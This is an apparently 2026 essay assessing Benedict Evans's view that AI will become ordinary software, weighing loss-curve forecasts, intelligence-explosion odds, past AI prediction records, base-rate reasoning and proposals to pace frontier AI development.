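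Whether the new line continues depends on what caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out, but if AI has begun to speed up the research itself, the fall could continue or steepen. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little text to test on. A forecaster cannot settle the matter from the data alone and needs some explanation of why loss is falling. Evans's demand for a theory is stronger here than it was against METR's chart, where the line happened to keep going.

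Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what people want to know. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss helps to predict a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indexes of capability show nothing like the recent break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

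Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied to OpenAI's graph, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". His views are about as far from Evans's as anyone's in the debate, but this remark is consistent with Evans's argument. Developers can calculate something like the rocket's thrust, but they cannot predict which capabilities will appear as models improve.

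### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast from the end of November, Patel (2026) brought together two forecasters who know this evidence well. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, was one of the two Epoch AI researchers who had compared their timelines, and his was the longer. Patel asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI research, which produces better AIs, and the cycle continues until the AIs are more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this happening before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil at around 20%.

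Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether the cycle can sustain itself on a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. As a simplified example, suppose an improvement of size 1 enables AIs to find a further improvement of size *r*, which leads to one of size *r*², and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the improvements shrink towards zero and add up to only 2. If *r* is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last until something else runs short. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that the cycle would last long. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then most likely accelerate a lot.

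Recent evidence bears more on when the cycle starts than on how strong it is. Earlier in November, METR assessed AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Newsroom America describes its estimate as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took this as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

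Evans is right that neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil can derive a percentage from a theory. But he describes such estimates as instinctive, which overlooks how forecasters revise them in response to evidence. Erdil told Epoch AI in 2025 that he had shortened his expected wait for an AI that could do any remote job from 40 years in late 2023 to about 30. He said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and AI companies' revenue, and he gave more weight to the revenue. His median for full automation, a slightly different milestone, is now 2040.

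Erdil also recalled that in 2023 his timelines and Kokotajlo's had differed by about a factor of ten. Their present gap, between 20% and 50%, is smaller than it sounds. Moving from 20% to 50% means moving from odds of one to four to even odds, so Erdil would get there after seeing evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. Both of them say the difference is not huge. Kokotajlo has the better record on the speed of recent progress, since *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts that Todd scored. But those predictions covered a period when people were doing most of the research, and nobody has yet seen how fast AI improves when they are not.

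## Past AI waves, the expectation of ordinary software, and the risk

### Minsky's three to eight years

Part of Evans's case is that people have expected human-level AI before and were wrong, an argument that needs no theory of intelligence. According to Evans, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, claimed in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "three to eight years".

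The quotation comes from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky told him this "with quiet certitude". Minsky said the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers thought this a little wishful and commonly asked to be given 15 years.

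Minsky denied having said it. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected the evidence. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal of the article, and in a 1997 interview Minsky called the quotation "made up". Darrach was careless elsewhere in the article. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also describes hurrying after the robot as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said his team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him.

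On the other hand, Minsky liked to provoke people. The science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky made it three times. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, and Evans should have mentioned the dispute.

Evans could have used better-documented examples. In 1967 Minsky wrote, under his own name, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive growth in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

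### How many waves there were

Evans writes that a wave of excitement about something like AGI has come "every few decades since 1946". Muehlhauser's history only partly supports this. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Near the end of that period, DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI funding, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill.

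The second wave, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to one narrow job. One, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Few experts at the time were forecasting human-level AI, partly because they remembered the 1960s. The disappointment that followed was mainly with expert systems as a product.

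Evans's history is about the most quotable people of one period, and even in the first wave many researchers did not share Minsky's optimism. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group therefore predicted a date after 2022, and they were right.

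### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers a larger and less selective set of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the two then counted how far ahead that year was.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from failed ones. They also found no support for a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's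 expected death.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, adding that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

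Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups clearly differ. This doesn't necessarily mean that AGI researchers know more, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats this as a plausible source of bias towards early dates, along with the tendency of optimistic predictions to be published. It still rates AI forecasts as "potentially fairly informative", though less reliable than many other kinds. These biases might justify pushing the early dates back somewhat if most forecasters had not underestimated progress in the last few years.

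### When AI becomes software

Evans also repeats an old joke that people call a technology AI only until it works, and then call it software. This habit is known as the AI effect. He opens the May 2025 edition of *AI eats the world* with a version he credits to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever machines can't do yet". (Tesler said his remark was about intelligence, not AI.) Evans then lists databases, which offered superhuman memory in 1975, and machine learning, which was "AI!" in 2015. By 2025 both were software. For language models he writes "2035: software?"

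In the 2024 essay, Evans suggests that "AGI" could also come to mean ordinary software. People invented the term because "AI" had already taken on that meaning, and they will need another if the same happens to "AGI".

This is quite plausible, but renaming a machine does not make it less capable. If a program could do every office job, people might well call it software ten years later, but hardly anyone would have the same job as before. "It'll just be software" can mean that people will get used to AI, or that AI will change the world no more than earlier software did. The AI effect is evidence only for the first claim, and Evans's conclusion depends on the second.

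### What supports a default

At the end of the essay, Evans concludes, "By default, though, this will follow all the other waves of AI", meaning that it will become ordinary software. If nobody knows whether AGI is near, he needs a reason to treat that outcome as the default.

The obvious reason is the base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. No earlier wave produced AGI. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at

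1/(*n* + 2)

The rule gives this wave a one in four chance of producing AGI if both earlier waves count as failures. If only the first counts, because the second was about expert systems, the chance is one in three. The rule is crude because it treats the waves as repetitions of the same experiment and assumes that the forecaster began with no opinion about the odds. It still shows that two failures prove little. Someone who relied on them entirely could say that this wave would probably end in ordinary software, but would still have to take AGI seriously.

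A prediction based on past cases also depends on which cases are chosen. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, from 2023, Scott Alexander imagines someone arguing that none of a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, so AI won't. An opponent could answer that more intelligent human species have replaced earlier ones and wiped them out about a dozen times. The first set of cases gives a base rate of about 0%, and the second gives about 100%. People on the website LessWrong call this "reference class tennis", and Alexander argues that each side must then defend its choice of cases. In his essay, Evans takes the earlier waves of AI as the natural comparison without defending that choice, although he has just warned that past errors do not show that researchers are wrong now.

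### From AGI to adoption

In his 2024 essay, Evans compared current AI with earlier waves of AI, which mostly disappointed. In his November 2025 presentation and the May 2026 edition, he compares it with PCs, the web and smartphones, which succeeded on an enormous scale. He still expects AI to end up as software, but on the scale of the internet. This is the clearest change in his position, and it makes his default expectation much less dismissive than it sounded in 2024.

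In his interview with Farnam Street, Evans calls himself a "centrist" between people who expect little from AI and people who compare it to electricity or the industrial revolution. He also says in that interview that he expects AI's effect on employment to resemble that of earlier platform shifts. In his mid-2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he compared AI's position to the internet's in 1997, early and exciting, with deep uncertainty about what would come next.

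His word "only", in "only as big as the internet", fits badly with the rest of his view. In the November 2025 presentation he repeats the argument of his 2024 essay, saying that this platform shift differs from earlier ones because nobody knows how much better the technology could get. But putting an upper limit on AI's importance means forecasting how good the models will become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, makes a similar complaint about people who list the only things AI will do, since it keeps acquiring abilities that nobody had considered.

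Most of Evans's recent work is about adoption instead. In a 2026 passage that Willison quotes, he says that if people use a chatbot a couple of times a week at most, "it hasn't changed their life". OpenAI explains this as a gap between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects this explanation is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need. The three headings of his May 2026 presentation are capital, deployment and change, and AGI is not among them.

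In his September 2026 essay *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans explains why adoption is slow. A model that can write any program is useful only to someone who realises that a program would help, and most people don't look at their work that way. A very good divorce lawyer thinks about cases and clients, not about what great legal software would do. Even when someone spots an opportunity, such as a new way of paying invoices, the change might involve 500 people in five departments, three existing systems and four sets of regulations, and the company would take 18 months to decide on it. Once an improvised solution matters to the business, the company needs security, audits and somebody to hold responsible, so it buys a proper product. A small firm that hires five graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, but PwC, which hires three or four thousand, uses dedicated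 software.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general version of this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products, and they argue that the last step can go only as fast as human institutions change. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They think AI is a tool that people can remain in control of.

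This supports the default better than the history of AI does, because it rests on how companies behave rather than on how many waves have failed. But it has limits. Evans describes engineers who walk around a law firm and notice what the lawyers could automate. An AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs could presumably do that too, so the lawyers' lack of interest in software would matter less. The 500 people and the four sets of regulations would remain, at least until a competitor started without them.

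Evans also says that everybody in Silicon Valley is a tool-builder. If so, law firms will probably adopt AI slowly and AI companies very quickly. The people who worry most about AGI expect the danger to start inside AI companies, with models that improve other models, and slow purchasing at PwC would not prevent that.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, rejects the default outright. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 (Clark 2026, in *Import AI 477*), he told economists and bankers to expect significant and rapid change. He thinks the world is in the early stages of the singularity, a time when AI advances too fast for people to foresee the results. His main reason is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Clark acknowledges his obvious interest in the subject, describing himself as both a narrator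 of AI's progress and one of the people causing it. Evans's evidence on adoption is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change as fast as Clark expects, but it has little bearing on what AI can do in science.

### Worry or shrug

Evans knows that his argument doesn't rule out the danger. He quotes a passage from P. G. Wodehouse's *Right Ho, Jeeves* (1934), whose narrator, Bertie Wooster, has read about people trying to split the atom with no idea what will happen if they succeed. "It may be all right," Wooster thinks, but then again it may not. Evans asks whether people should worry about such a risk or shrug.

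In 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe did the calculations and found it extremely unlikely. Evans could reply that Bethe had a theory of nuclear reactions, while AI researchers have no comparable theory. But they can still test their models for dangerous abilities, which is less reassuring than a calculation but more useful than doing nothing.

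Evans also mentions Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain infinite happiness if they were right. The same reasoning applies to precautions. If a precaution costs *C*, reduces the chance of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, and the catastrophe would cost *L*, it is worth taking when

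Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Pascal made the stakes infinite, so even the tiniest chance was enough to justify belief. Many philosophers distrust his wager because the same reasoning would work equally well for any invented god. The case for worrying about AI does not depend on infinite stakes or tiny chances. In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. A precaution that reduced that chance by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of today's eight billion people. The precaution could be worthwhile even if his estimate is far too high.

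Evans also compares the risk to that from meteorites. People know that they are real and could destroy mankind, he writes, "And yet, we're not really looking for them." This is wrong, because NASA set out in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and had done so by 2011. In 2005 Congress extended the search to asteroids of at least 140 metres, and astronomers had found a little under half of those when Evans wrote. In 2022 NASA also changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it as a test. So governments do sometimes spend money on guarding against an unlikely catastrophe, and this search has ruled out most of the worst impacts for the next century.

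### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander's 2023 post was a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to conclude that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, he says, nobody would relax just because they didn't know what to expect. He objected to Cowen's inference even though he thought it more likely than not that humanity would get through.

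Astral Codex Ten is less convincing on what to do instead. Alexander says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person could be equally ignorant about whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or leave everyone in peace. Only one of these can happen, so they cannot each have a 50% chance, and ignorance alone does not justify a pessimistic estimate any more than an optimistic one.

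Evans comes close to the fallacy but doesn't quite commit it. After an essay about how little anyone knows, he writes that "life will go on" and adds that he prefers this answer, which isn't evidence for it. But he also makes two arguments that Cowen's post lacked, one from the earlier waves and the other about what anybody could do. The first is weak, as the arithmetic of the waves suggests, so much of his case depends on the second.

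### Banning mathematics

Evans argues that even if the doomers are right, "in the end, you can't ban mathematics." The methods are public, and open-source models are spreading. Training a leading model takes many expensive chips for now, but he expects models to be more efficient and chips to be everywhere within a decade. He compares this to a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a garage from household materials, which he suggests would be very hard to prevent. In terms of the inequality above, he is claiming that Δ*p* is close to zero.

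He may well be right about a permanent ban. But a delay can be valuable even if AGI is inevitable, because it gives people time to prepare. If someone discovered how to make Evans's garage bomb, a few years' warning would help a great deal. Computer security is a more realistic example. Mowshowitz reports that at the beginning of December 2026, after advances in breaking encryption, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to new encryption methods. That advice helps only if people can act on it before attackers can use those advances.

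The proposals of 2026 are mostly about delay. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and that let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

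Ninety days is negligible on Evans's "scale of decades", but it is most of a doubling by METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The proposals also rely on leading models needing huge numbers of chips, which means that few companies can build them and that a government can find and inspect those companies. Evans describes this condition as temporary, and if he is right that it will last only about a decade, that is a reason to act early.

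Two of his doubts still apply. In 2024 he suspected that some companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". His other doubt is about everyone the law would not reach. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about AI than Evans is, thinks that some new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. A law that slowed only those companies would reduce their lead, and the delay would do less good the closer their competitors were.
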